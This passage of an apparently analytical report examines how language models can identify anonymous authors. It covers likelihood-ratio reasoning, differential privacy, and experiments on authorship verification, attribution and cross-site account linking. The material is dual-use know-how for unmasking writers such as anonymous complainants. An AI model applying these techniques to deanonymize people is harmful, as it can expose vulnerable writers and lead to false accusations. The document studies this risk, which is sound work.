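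Forensic text comparison applies the same reasoning to threatening letters, disputed wills and similar documents. The analyst has to consider how similar the questioned text is to the suspect's writing and how common the shared features are in other people's writing. If two texts match perfectly on a feature that nearly everyone shares, the match is almost no evidence that they share an author. Analysts who work this way report the likelihood ratio and leave the prior odds to the court, because those odds depend on non-linguistic matters such as motive and opportunity.

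The value of a clue also depends on who the other possible authors are. If the manager's firm is American and one employee in twenty uses British spelling, that spelling in the complaint is strong evidence, but in a British firm it would be worthless. A language model given only the complaint lacks this context and the manager has it, so an answer that seems harmless from the complaint alone may greatly help the manager identify the author.

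### A worked example with 200 candidates

Suppose that an anonymous text has 200 possible authors, all equally likely, and that one of them is called Anna. A model gives two judgements that point to her, one about punctuation and one about vocabulary, each with a likelihood ratio of 20. The prior odds for Anna are 1 to 199. If the judgements are independent, their ratios multiply:

$$\frac{1}{199} \times 20 \times 20 = \frac{400}{199} \approx 2.0$$

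Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of about 67%. If the vocabulary judgement only restates the punctuation judgement, it adds no evidence, and the odds are 20 to 199, or about 9%.

A ratio of 20 would arise if Anna always had a certain habit and one in twenty other people had it too. About ten of the other 199 candidates would then share the habit, making her one of about eleven suspects. If the text also showed a second, independent habit with the same ratio, we would expect only a twentieth of those ten, or half a person on average, to have both. Anna would then be the most likely author, though that would be far from certain.

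Most real cases fall between these two extremes. The general rule is

$$LR(E_1, E_2) = LR(E_1) \times LR(E_2 \mid E_1)$$

where the last term measures how much $E_2$ adds once $E_1$ is known. If the vocabulary judgement is worth only 4 after the punctuation judgement, the combined ratio is 80. The table gives the results for this and several other cases.

| Candidates and judgements | Prior odds | Combined ratio | Probability for Anna |
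|---|---|---|---|
| 200 candidates, vocabulary repeats punctuation | 1 to 199 | 20 | 9% |
| 200 candidates, partly dependent judgements | 1 to 199 | 80 | 29% |
| 200 candidates, independent judgements | 1 to 199 | 400 | 67% |
| As above, with a 50% chance that the author isn't listed | 1 to 399 | 400 | 50% |
| 20 candidates, one judgement | 1 to 19 | 20 | 51% |
| 20 candidates, independent judgements | 1 to 19 | 400 | 95% |

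The last two rows describe a firm the size of the manager's. A single judgement that leaves Anna at 9% in a large organisation puts her slightly above 50% in a small one. People in small groups are therefore most at risk from a model that withholds the name but still describes the writing.

### Why one model's judgements overlap

The 67% figure requires the judgements to be independent of one another, both among texts that Anna wrote and among texts that other people wrote. Judgements from one model about one text rarely meet this condition.

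Permitted answers can overlap because they draw on the same words. If the complaint drops articles, that habit may shape a style description, a similarity judgement and a ranking. Someone who treats these as three separate clues then counts one habit three times. Different habits can also share a cause. A writer whose first language has no articles may also choose unusual prepositions, so the prepositions add less evidence once a reader knows about the missing articles.

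The same model also gives every answer, so if it wrongly associates accounting terms with one employee, perhaps because the samples of her writing happen to be about accounts, the mistake can affect all of them. Asking again doesn't remove such errors. In the repeated Reddit runs, Fable 5.2 was usually wrong about the same comments. The errors may overlap more within a single conversation, because the model's earlier answers are part of the input for later ones.

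Candidates can also resemble each other, as Piper's friends apparently did. If Anna and a colleague write alike, a clue that favours her over the average employee may hardly favour her over him. The likelihood ratio against the average employee is then misleading, because the manager most needs to tell her apart from him.

The amount that a model's answers can reveal about an author is also limited. Under the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, processing data can't increase the information they contain about something else. All of a model's answers about a text derive from that text, the samples the user supplies, what the model learned in training and some random variation, so together they can't contain more information about the author than those sources do. A very short note may contain too little information to identify its author, however many questions someone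 asks.

The ceiling doesn't protect a writer whose text is distinctive, though. The manager may already have the complaint and the staff emails but lack the skill to compare them. The manager can then learn a great deal from a model's answers, even though the information was already in the documents.

### When the author is not on the list

So far the calculation has assumed that one of the 200 candidates wrote the text. If there is a 50% chance that the author is somebody else, Anna's prior probability falls from 1 in 200 to 1 in 400, and her prior odds become 1 to 399. Two independent judgements then give odds of 400 to 399, or about 50%. (This assumes that an unlisted author is as likely to share Anna's habits as an innocent colleague is.)

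The danger is greater for an investigator who checks every candidate. Suppose the author is not on the list, and each of the 200 candidates has a 1 in 400 chance of sharing both habits in the text. The probability of at least one match is about 39%, and the probability of exactly one is about 30%. An investigator who finds exactly one match and assumes the author is on the list will be certain that an innocent person wrote the text.

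This mistake is easy to make with a ranking, because someone always comes first, even when the author isn't on the list. Judging how likely it is that the list omits the author requires facts from outside the text, such as whether former employees, relatives or customers could also have known about the unpaid overtime.

### A guarantee that covers many answers

Database researchers eventually stopped trying to decide which questions were safe and looked for a limit on how much all the answers together could reveal. Differential privacy, the best-known definition of such a limit, requires some randomness in the answers. As Dwork and Roth explain, it ensures that any sequence of answers is almost equally likely whether or not a given person's record is in the database. A parameter called ε (epsilon) sets how close the two probabilities must be, and smaller values give more privacy but less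 accuracy.

The same definition can be applied to authorship. It would require that for any two candidates $A$ and $B$, and any possible answer $a$,

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{P(a \mid A \text{ wrote the text})}{P(a \mid B \text{ wrote the text})} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

The fraction in the middle is the likelihood ratio between the two candidates, so ε caps how strong a clue any single answer can be.

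Caps of this kind compose, meaning that a cap on each answer implies a cap on the whole sequence. Suppose that each of $k$ answers meets the requirement, whatever the earlier answers were. The likelihood ratio for the whole sequence is the product of the ratios for each answer given those before it. Each factor is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so $k$ answers can shift the odds between two candidates by a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. This holds even if the answers depend on each other and the user chooses each question based on earlier replies.

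With ε = 0.1, ten answers can multiply the odds by at most 2.7, so Anna's probability could rise from 0.5% to about 1.3%. Fifty answers could multiply the odds by 148 and raise her probability to about 43%. The guarantee therefore works only if someone limits the number of questions or makes each answer less accurate. For comparison, a clue with a likelihood ratio of 20 requires an ε of about 3.

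Language models offer no such guarantee. Their answers vary at random from run to run, but nobody has tuned that variation to hide the author, and the likelihood ratio of a single answer has no known cap. If a text contains a misspelling that only one candidate makes, one sentence from the model about spelling could identify that candidate.

Developers can apply differential privacy during training. NIST, the US standards agency, describes differential privacy as a measure of the risk to people whose information appears in a dataset. It doesn't protect someone who has never published anything and whose complaint a manager pastes into a chat window, because that person isn't in the training data. Prolific writers appear in the data many times, and the guarantee weakens with each record. If every post counts as one record and ε is 0.1, the bound for an author of 500 posts is $e^{50}$, which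 is too large to protect them in practice.

The guarantee also doesn't cover general knowledge. Dwork and Roth give the example of a study that finds smoking causes cancer. The study may lead an insurer to raise a smoker's premiums, whether or not he took part, and differential privacy doesn't count this as a breach. Similarly, a model can learn from millions of other people how speakers of a certain language tend to write English, and then recognise those habits in a stranger's text.

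It would be hard to build a useful model that met the requirement for authorship. If a description of style were almost equally likely whoever had written the text, it would contain little information about the style. Random noise works better for a total over thousands of people, because one person's record barely changes the total. For a single text by a single author, hiding the author conflicts much more directly with answering accurately.

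Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, found a similar conflict in protecting people who report wrongdoing. An auditor uses their reports to choose what to audit, and the organisation under audit may work out from those choices who made a report. Richter and Kusner require that one report changes the probability of any outcome, over the whole history of audit choices, by no more than a small number δ (delta). A natural way to achieve this is to add randomness to the auditor's choices. They prove that this method can never beat purely random auditing by more than δ, however long it runs, so the auditor can make very little use of the report.

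### Empty answers and false accusations

The theory shows how to combine likelihood ratios, but only experiments can measure them and so establish whether a language model's answer is informative. If a model describes a text as "clear, direct and informal", and this fits nearly everybody on the list, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. If it is exactly 1, a hundred such answers are no more informative than one, because 1 multiplied by itself is still 1. A detailed description that the model has invented is also uninformative if the model would have been just as likely to invent it for any other author.

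A model's stated confidence can't replace that measurement. A user who believed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's confident but mostly wrong answers would accuse many people of writing things they didn't write.

Treating repeated judgements as independent makes the problem worse. Suppose the manager in a firm of 200 receives three judgements against Anna, each with a ratio of 20, and all three rest on her dropped articles. If the manager treats them as independent, the combined ratio is 8,000 and Anna seems about 98% likely to be the author. The correct figure is still 9%, so a manager who acts on such evidence will accuse an innocent person about ten times out of eleven.

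A wrong inference can still do harm. Dwork and Roth describe a man who has bought bread regularly for years and suddenly almost stops. An analyst concludes that the man probably has diabetes, and the man is harmed whether or not he has it. A wrong inference also harms an employee who loses their job over a complaint that somebody else wrote. The employee may find it harder to prove their innocence if the manager believes that several separate tests pointed to them.

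## Experiments on describing style and comparing two texts

A likelihood ratio is only as reliable as the error rates used to calculate it. Researchers have carefully measured those rates for one kind of indirect request, asking whether the same person wrote two texts. There is much less evidence on how much a style description narrows down the possible authors.

### Scoring a verdict on two texts

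A verification test gives a method pairs of texts, and for each pair the method must answer "same author" or "different authors". Most tests contain equal numbers of both kinds, so guessing is right half the time. Precision and recall apply here to "same author" verdicts instead of names, and the F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

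A useless method can get a higher F1 than a useful one. *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?* (Huang, Chen and Shu, 2024) included a baseline that used BERT, an older language model, to turn each text into a list of numbers. The numbers for any two texts were so alike that this baseline answered "same author" every time. Its precision was 50%, its recall 100% and its F1 67%. A simple comparison of word frequencies got 73% of the email pairs right but had a lower F1, 64%. Many later studies report macro F1, which averages the F1 for "same author" with the F1 for "different authors". On that measure, the BERT baseline scores 33% and random guessing about 50%.

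For identifying a writer, the likelihood ratio of a "same author" verdict matters more. This is the rate of correct matches divided by the rate of false ones. If a method is right about 80% of same-author pairs and 80% of different-author pairs, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. In the firm with twenty employees, a match would raise the probability that a particular employee wrote the complaint from 5% to about 17%. If the manager compared the complaint with everybody's emails, nearly four innocent employees would match on average. At 90% accuracy, the ratio would be 9, a match would raise the probability to 32%, and about two innocent employees would match.

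### The first tests with GPT-4

Huang, Chen and Shu used emails from senior managers at Enron, an American energy company, and blog posts from 2004 or earlier. They sampled 30 pairs from each collection, half of them by the same author, and ran the test three times. The models had no training for the task. GPT-4 Turbo did best, and it improved further when the researchers told it to focus on features that forensic linguists examine rather than on the topic.

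The verification scores for these models appear only in charts, but the table gives the percentage of correct answers on a related task, picking the author of a text from ten candidates.

| Method | Blogs | Blogs, with linguistic guidance | Emails | Emails, with linguistic guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 37 | 87 | 73 | 90 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20 | 40 | 23 | 23 |
| BERT | 50 | – | 47 | – |

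The guidance raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on blogs from 11 correct answers out of 30 to 26 but did not improve GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on emails, so it seems to help only a model that can already use it. The samples were tiny. Both collections had been public for years, so the models may have seen some of the texts in training.

The models date from 2023, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The observation that has held up better is that the models tended to answer "different authors" for any two texts when same-author and different-author pairs weren't balanced. This tendency can make a model look more skilled than it is. In the manager's firm, a model that always answered "different" would be correct for 19 of the 20 employees but would never find the author.

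### Newer verification results

Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026), in *When Writing Style Drifts*, tested verification on more than 150,000 pairs of German texts from a fan fiction website. The site's users write stories, review each other's stories and chat in a forum, so one person's writing could be compared across genres. The researchers removed usernames and sign-offs, and took the two texts in each same-author pair from different stories or discussions so that a shared topic was less likely to reveal that one person wrote both.

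The best method was a version of Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model, that the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) on such pairs. The best macro F1 scores were 0.89 for two reviews, 0.80 for two stories, 0.78 for two forum posts and 0.77 for two texts from different genres. If the errors are evenly spread, a score of 0.89 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 8 for a match.

Gemma's lead depended on plenty of varied training data. When Kiefer and colleagues cut every training set to the same small size and standardised every text at 500 words, a conventional classifier using thousands of hand-designed style measurements matched Gemma on forum posts.

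Their English results show how much training can matter. An earlier team had tested Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, on a benchmark of news articles and tweets by the same journalists, without training it for the task. It scored 0.77 on pairs of articles, 0.79 on pairs of tweets and only 0.40 on mixed pairs of an article and a tweet. Gemma 4, fine-tuned on the mixed pairs, scored 0.83, 0.88 and 0.87 respectively. Gemma 4 is also much newer than Llama 3, so training may not explain the whole difference.

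A model may have more information about authorship than its written verdict conveys. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilities that a model assigns to words to measure how well the style of one text carries over to another. At similar model sizes, this substantially outperformed methods that ask the model for a verdict. An ordinary chat window shows only the written answer, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can also read the probabilities.

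### The PAN competitions

The PAN workshop series has run competitions in authorship analysis since 2007. According to Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of PAN 2026*, a competition on detecting AI-written text replaced its long series on verification in 2024. PAN still runs a related task in which systems must find the points in a text where the author changes. In the 2025 edition, systems had to decide whether the same person wrote each pair of neighbouring sentences, which amounts to verification on very short texts.

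The task has three difficulty levels. In the easy set, a change of author often comes with a change of topic. The medium set keeps to one topic, and the hard set also uses authors with similar styles. *Better Call Claude* (Römisch, Gorovaia and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models without training them on the task, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best by a wide margin. *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings* (Sung, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with trained systems built on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, and on Mistral, a larger open-weight model. The scores are macro F1.

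| System | 2025 easy | 2025 medium | 2025 hard | 2026 easy | 2026 medium | 2026 hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, untrained | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.66 | – | – | – |
| DeBERTa, trained | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| DeBERTa and Mistral, trained | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

In 2025, Römisch and colleagues found that Claude matched a trained system on the medium set but fell well behind on the hard one. They helped the models by telling them roughly how many authors to expect, which nobody would know in a real case.

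In 2026 PAN replaced Reddit comments with fan fiction. The new training set was much larger, but scores on the medium and hard sets fell. Sung and colleagues suspect that the systems had done well on the Reddit data by learning transition words rather than differences in style. The 2026 figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers tuned their decision threshold on the same texts they used for scoring. Perfect scores on the easy set show that a system needs little knowledge of style when the topic changes with the author.

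### Measurements and written summaries of style

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, come closest to testing how useful a style description is. They used two collections of news text, one of which has over 2.5 million articles and more than 13,000 named authors. In the main tests, the system had to pick out articles by only one, three or ten target reporters from a set in which half the articles were by others. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared the texts either unaided or with measurements such as average sentence length and punctuation count.

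| Test | F1, GPT-4.1 alone | F1, with measurements |
|---|---|---|
| One reporter, 10 sample articles, no stored profile | 0.500 | 0.645 |
| One reporter, profile from 10 articles | 0.654 | 0.674 |
| One reporter, profile from 500 articles | 0.681 | 0.827 |
| Three reporters, profiles from 500 articles each | 0.198 | 0.595 |

The score of 0.500 in the first row is no better than guessing. The unaided model kept concluding that two articles differed greatly in style even when both were ordinary, formal news reports. Huang, Chen and Shu had seen the same bias towards "different authors" in older models.

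The measurements added little when the system had ten articles per reporter and a great deal when it had 500, although the benefit levelled off at around 300. Zhang and Zhang ran the system with one kind of evidence at a time to see which kinds mattered.

| Evidence | One reporter | Three reporters | Ten reporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary measurements | 0.728 | 0.524 | 0.298 |
| Sentence and punctuation measurements | 0.620 | 0.446 | 0.308 |
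| Readability score | 0.545 | 0.199 | 0.120 |
| Tone and subjectivity | 0.579 | 0.245 | 0.089 |
| The model's written style summary | 0.654 | 0.188 | 0.094 |
| Everything together | 0.827 | 0.595 | 0.363 |

The written summary was the second most useful kind of evidence for recognising a single reporter. With three reporters it was almost useless, while the vocabulary measurements kept most of their value. A general summary of one reporter's style probably fits many of their colleagues too.

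The experiment doesn't show how much the language model contributes, because the results don't include a simple classifier that uses the same measurements without a language model. Several measurements, such as the number of different words, also grow with the length of an article, so the system may partly be recognising who writes long pieces. When the system had to find its own candidates among the stored profiles, it ranked the true author first for only 7.8% of articles.

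### Whether the description explains the verdict

A model can reach the right verdict but describe the evidence falsely. Huang, Chen and Shu give an example in which GPT-4 compares two film reviews by the same person. Without guidance, it mixed up which review was about which film and answered that the authors were different. When the researchers told it to consider grammar, it gave the same wrong answer and claimed that the second review had no parentheses, although that review has two pairs. With the fullest guidance, it correctly answered that one person wrote both, but it cited the occasional use of ellipses as one of its reasons, and neither review contains any.

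To look for patterns beyond a single example, Desai and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol sort many explanations by the topics they mentioned. In Fable 5.2's answers about 5,000 of the ICML reviews, remarks about form and layout were associated with wrong names (r = −0.36), while references to prior work and technical reasoning were associated with correct ones. Describing the writer as a "researcher" or "anonymous" was also among the strongest signs of a wrong answer, and usually came with low confidence.

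The simplest explanation is that a model can cite something specific when it recognises a reviewer, and otherwise makes comments that would fit any review. However, the correlation is moderate, and it doesn't show that the model based its answer on the features it cited. The models also gave these explanations when trying to name somebody, and a model that describes style after declining to name the author may choose different features.

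Changing a cited feature and repeating the question is a better test. Desai and colleagues did this with models that judged whether a human or an AI had written a text. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before modern language models. On texts that an AI had written from a person's ideas, its accuracy about who wrote the prose was 80% overall but only 35% when it used this argument. The dates do not seem to have caused these mistakes, though. When the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents, at most four of Opus 5.5's verdicts on the prose changed, no more than when they just reran the test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did depend on the dates, and changed 30 of its verdicts about who had supplied the ideas.

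Gemini 4 Argon with web search found support for 95.9% of the 5,414 factual claims it assessed in explanations for 2,000 ICML reviews. Checking these facts doesn't show why a name was chosen, because a true statement about a researcher's field may have played no part in the choice.

Whether the description caused the verdict matters little to a writer at risk, because a manager can use an accurate remark about dropped articles to identify the writer even if the model didn't rely on it. If the model invented the remark, it may lead the manager to the wrong employee.

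### Separating style from subject matter

The link between correct names and references to prior work suggests that models often identify people by what they write about. To test how well a model could identify authors from the topic alone, Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers on language processing that the Pangram detector labelled as human-written. They gave Opus 5.5 either five keywords or the title and abstract, and asked it to name one junior and one senior researcher working on the problem. They told it they were not asking who wrote the paper. A name counted as correct if it belonged to any of the paper's authors.

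| What Opus 5.5 received | Papers for which it named an author |
|---|---|
| Five topic keywords | 12% |
| Title and abstract | 53% |
| Full text | 76% |

The model named an author of about four papers from keywords, 18 from the abstract and 26 from the full text. A topic alone is therefore seldom enough to identify an author, but a precise description of a project often is. The second row is also relevant to refusals, because the model named an author of more than half the papers while answering a question about expertise.

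The rise from 53% to 76% doesn't measure style, because a full paper contains more subject matter than its abstract, including datasets, methods and citations. The abstract already has the authors' style. A cleaner test of style would keep the content fixed and change only the wording.

An anonymous complaint can reveal its author in the same way. If it describes a payroll error that only three people knew about, a summary that doesn't mention style may still narrow the author down to those three.

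### Answers from models that were not refusing

These experiments measure how useful a model's answer is when it gives one. Most of the models did not refuse, since the trained verification systems are designed to return a verdict on every pair and the general-purpose models mostly did what the researchers asked. Zhang and Zhang report that the safeguards they encountered typically stopped only overt requests to unmask an author, but they observed this while building their system and give no refusal rate.

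None of the studies measured how informative a model's other answers about a text are when it has refused to name the author. The results for models willing to name authors may not carry over. Training a model to refuse could also make its style descriptions vaguer, in which case the scores above would overstate the risk. But the scores could also understate it, because Fable 5.2 in Claude Code refused to name many writers it knew well, and its remarks about them might be unusually specific.

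The choice of texts is another limit. Fan fiction, news, old blogs and Reddit comments are much easier to collect with reliable author labels than complaints by frightened employees, and people who fear exposure may write differently.

### How pairwise judgements go wrong

When Kiefer and colleagues plotted their style measurements for each author in each genre, the points grouped mainly by genre rather than by author. Two business emails by different employees may therefore look more alike than a business email and an angry public complaint by the same employee, which are the two genres the manager in the example would be comparing.

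Style also changes with time. The best model scored 0.90 on reviews written less than a year apart and 0.69 on reviews written nine to ten years apart. If the errors are evenly spread, the likelihood ratio of a match falls from 9 to about 2. Scores on forum posts fell less, from 0.76 to 0.68, but they started lower.

Short texts contain less evidence of an author's style. Sung and colleagues improved most of their scores slightly by giving the system several sentences on each side of a possible change. Kiefer and colleagues excluded texts under 50 words, so their results don't apply to a two-line message.

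People in one subculture may share vocabulary, jokes and punctuation, as Piper suspected when Claude attributed her friend's messages to other members of the same circle. No study here isolates this effect. The nearest controlled test is PAN's hard set, which has similar writers on a single topic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 0.66 on it, compared with about 0.49 for placing three changes at random. Its errors tended to increase with the number of changes it reported, so it seems to have reported changes of author where there were none.

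The order in which a model receives two texts can affect its verdict, though the evidence comes from models that judge quality, not authorship. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), three fairly small models compared 1,120 pairs of answers, and between 25% and 76% of their verdicts were inconsistent when the order was reversed. *LCES* (2025) reports that one small model changed 51.4% of its verdicts on pairs of student essays, while larger models changed fewer. *OSCAR* (2026) reports the most extreme case, a judge that chose the first response more than 99% of the time. Order may matter less when a model is asked whether two texts share an author than when it is asked which of two employees writes more like the complaint, because only the second question requires choosing between two texts.

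Judgements about three texts can also contradict each other. Suppose the manager compares the complaint with an email and a report, both of which Anna wrote and signed. The model answers that the complaint has the same author as the email but a different author from the report. One of these answers must be wrong, but the answers don't show which.

Such contradictions are common even with a fairly good method. If each verdict is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the two verdicts disagree in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases. This rate is the same whether or not Anna wrote the complaint, so a disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way. A manager who remembers the match with the email but forgets the mismatch with the report would instead use a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of Anna having written the complaint.

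## Experiments on choosing among candidate authors

A ranking always puts somebody first, so its accuracy means little without a comparison with chance. A random pick from ten candidates is right 10% of the time, and a random pick from five is right 20% of the time. To compare lists of different lengths, suppose that all $n$ candidates are equally likely beforehand and that a model ranks the true author first with probability $p$. It then ranks any one innocent candidate first with an average probability of $(1-p)/(n-1)$, so first place has a likelihood ratio of

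$$LR = \frac{p\,(n-1)}{1-p}$$

For random guessing the ratio is 1. A model that picks correctly from ten people half the time has a ratio of 9.

### Early tests with known samples

In *AIDBench*, Wen, Guo and Zhang (2024) were concerned about anonymous review systems, which give the same reviewer a different random identifier for each paper. They assembled research papers by 1,500 authors, blog posts by another 1,500, emails by 174 Enron employees, film reviews by 62 people and newspaper articles by 13 *Guardian* writers. In the main task they pooled all the texts of several authors, took one out, and had a model rank the rest by how likely they were to share its author. The model received no names or profiles. They report results well above chance. Such a ranking only links texts to each other, but if one of the linked texts is signed, it also suggests who wrote the others.

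The test on pairs of *Guardian* articles was deliberately hard. Articles by the same writer were on different topics and articles by different writers were on the same topic, so a model that relied on subject matter would do badly. When half of the 200 pairs shared an author, GPT-4 Turbo found 51.3% of the same-author pairs with a precision of 74.2%. These figures imply that it wrongly matched about 18% of the different-author pairs, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.9.

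When only a quarter of the pairs shared an author, the model's precision fell to 45.5%. Precision falls for any imperfect method when true matches become rarer, so such a drop is not enough to support Wen and colleagues' conclusion that models declare too many matches. GPT-4 Turbo, for one, declared a match for only about 35% of the balanced pairs. The conclusion does fit Baichuan2, a Chinese model that answered "same author" nearly every time.

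Hu, Zheng and Huang (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Authorship Attribution*, got much higher scores with short lists of candidates. For each test, they drew ten film reviewers or bloggers at random, took one known text by each, and checked whether their method could identify which of them wrote another text. With Llama 3, the method picked the right person about 85% of the time. Each experiment had 100 tests, so the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way.

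The method uses the probabilities that a model assigns to words, not a written answer. It measures how probable the questioned text $u$ is when it follows a known text $t_i$ by candidate $a_i$. If all the candidates are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(a_i \mid u) \approx \frac{P(u \mid t_i)}{\sum_j P(u \mid t_j)}$$

In one example, the log-probabilities of a film review under two candidates are −958.41 and −964.51. The difference of 6.1 makes the review $e^{6.1}$, or about 450, times more probable under the first candidate than under the second. Using 450 as the likelihood ratio in a real case would be a mistake, because the calculation assumes that the known texts are enough to tell each candidate from all the others, and a single review seldom is. The method can therefore rank the candidates correctly and still give odds that are far too extreme.

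Miralles-González and colleagues tried to make the same kind of method depend less on subject matter. They paraphrased each text in a neutral style, then measured how much a sample of a candidate's writing helped a model recover the original wording. When the true author was always among the candidates, their best model identified the author of 89% of the English fan fiction texts in PAN's 2019 collection and 70% to 71% of the texts in two other fiction collections. On a collection of corporate emails, no version got more than 24% right, and larger models did no better than small ones. That collection contains faulty messages and candidate lists of uneven length, so the result may not be a good guide to accuracy on email in general. Still, the files in the manager's firm are probably more like those emails than like fan fiction.

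Longer lists have also been feasible for computer code. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a study in which a model compared small groups of programmers in a tournament. The model picked the right programmer from among hundreds about two-thirds of the time, with a single code sample from each.

### Replacing samples with descriptions

In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the information in a writing sample is kept in a description of its style. They used three small open-weight models and blog posts from 2004.

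In the first experiment, the models saw only anonymous labels for the candidates. The best model was right 43.3% of the time with three candidates and 8.0% with fifteen, hardly better than the 33.3% and 6.7% expected by chance. This is unsurprising, since the labels contain no information about style. But the models did not spread their guesses evenly. With fifteen candidates, one model chose the same few labels most of the time. A model can therefore favour certain candidates for reasons unrelated to the text or the people.

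With one known post from each of ten candidates, the best combination of model and instructions attributed 13 of 30 texts correctly. With a description about a fifth as long in place of each post, the best combination attributed 10 of 30. A difference of three texts could easily be chance, so the descriptions may have kept most of the information the models could use. However, 10 was the best result from 48 combinations, the worst of which attributed only 2, and choosing the best one after seeing the results overstates how well descriptions work.

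In a third approach, Habib and colleagues scored every text on 768 traits, such as whether the author uses simple language, then ranked candidates by how closely their scores matched the text's, without using a language model to make the choice. The true author came first for 11 of the 30 texts and among the top three for 22. Chance would put the author in the top three for 9. Adjusting the method raised the number of first-place matches to 17, but they chose the adjustments on the same 30 texts, so 11 is the safer number. The top-three result matters more to someone like the manager, who could question three people almost as easily as one. Thirty texts are too few to say how often the method would work.

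### Five names and an abstract

A model can also rank candidate authors without any samples of their writing if its training data included information about them. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra gave two open-weight models a paper's title and abstract along with five names. One name was normally that of the paper's last author, and the other four belonged to people who had not worked on it. The papers came from 2024 and 2025, after the models' training data ended, and the researchers removed those with earlier preprints, so the models can't have memorized who wrote them, except perhaps in a few cases.

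How often the models ranked the true author first depended heavily on the other candidates. Qwen2.5 did so for 42% of papers when the other four candidates worked on similar topics, and for 69% when they came from a broad mix of fields. Llama 3 did so for 40% when the others worked on similar topics, and for 37% when they were closer colleagues drawn from another database.

The table compares these results with those from Hu and colleagues and from Habib and colleagues.

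| What the method had for each candidate | Candidates | Chance | Author ranked first | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues: one known text | 10 | 10% | 85% | 51 |
| Habib and colleagues: one known text | 10 | 10% | 43% | 7 |
| Habib and colleagues: a style description | 10 | 10% | 33% | 4.5 |
| Habib and colleagues: an anonymous label | 10 | 10% | 12% | 1.2 |
| Gloire and Mitra: a name, mixed fields | 5 | 20% | 69% | 9 |
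| Gloire and Mitra: a name, similar topics | 5 | 20% | 42% | 3 |

The ratios are averages, and they apply only to lists of the same kind. If the manager's candidates all do the same job, the last row is probably a better guide than the one before it.

In this study, twenty graduate researchers judged five papers each and scored 11%, well below the 20% expected from guessing. They ranked the true author last in 39% of cases. Perhaps they favoured better-known colleagues, or perhaps the scoring handled ties badly. Either way, the claim that models are nearly four times as accurate as people exaggerates the models' skill. The better model was about twice as accurate as guessing.

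Gloire and Mitra also tested more elaborate methods. Combining both models' rankings gave 41.8%, no better than Qwen2.5 alone, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. This is direct evidence that different models' judgements about the same text overlap. Having one model revise the other's ranking over several rounds lowered the score to 35.3%.

### Whether models favour famous names

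Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on thousands of published quotations. They measured an author's fame by the number of Google results for the name, and accuracy rose steadily with fame. Among authors of similar fame, the models still named white men more reliably than anyone else, by about ten percentage points for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the same held for anonymous texts, the risk of exposure would differ between groups, but published quotations are a poor test of this because the models may have seen them with the author's name attached.

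Desai and colleagues found that familiarity had an especially large effect in new fiction. Opus 5.5 named the author of 40 of 71 stories by writers it had rated as familiar, and of 1 of 135 stories by the other writers.

Both results show only that well-known authors are easier to recognise. The models in both studies named authors freely, so the scores don't show whether a model choosing from a list favours the most famous candidate when somebody else wrote the text. To test that, researchers would have to count how often the wrong answers named the most famous candidate. The closest evidence from lists suggests that prominence mattered little. In a version of Gloire and Mitra's test, a shortlist of about two names out of five contained the true author 54% of the time when this was the paper's most published author and 52% when it was the least published, compared with about 40% by chance.

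Fame could still distort a ranking of employees at the manager's firm if only one of them has published anything. If the model has information about only one of twenty employees, it might rank that person first for that reason alone.

### Matching accounts across databases

Besides the test on interview transcripts described in the evidence on refusals, Lermen and colleagues ran much larger experiments with thousands of accounts as candidates. In one, they started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for the same people among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. All 987 people had linked to their LinkedIn profile from their forum account, so the researchers knew the correct matches. Before the test, they removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts.

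Their system used language models to summarise what people had revealed about themselves, searched for similar summaries, and then used a model to reason about the closest candidates. The model also output a confidence level, so the researchers could discard doubtful matches until 99% of the rest were correct. They compared the system with a classical method adapted from an attack that linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews.

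Two further experiments used Reddit. In one, the system had to link people's comments in the main film forum to their comments in smaller film forums. In the other, it had to link people's older comments to their newer ones after a one-year gap. The table gives recall at 99% precision.

| Experiment | Classical method | Search alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 0.1% | 4.4% | 45.1% |
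| Reddit film communities | 0% | – | 2.8% |
| Reddit, older to newer comments | 0.2% | 16.0% | 38.4% |

Most of the gain in the first row comes from the reasoning stage. Search narrowed the candidates well but often failed to rank the right person first. The 45.1% figure is less certain than it looks, though, because the same paper's discussion of database size gives 33.0% for what appears to be the same test.

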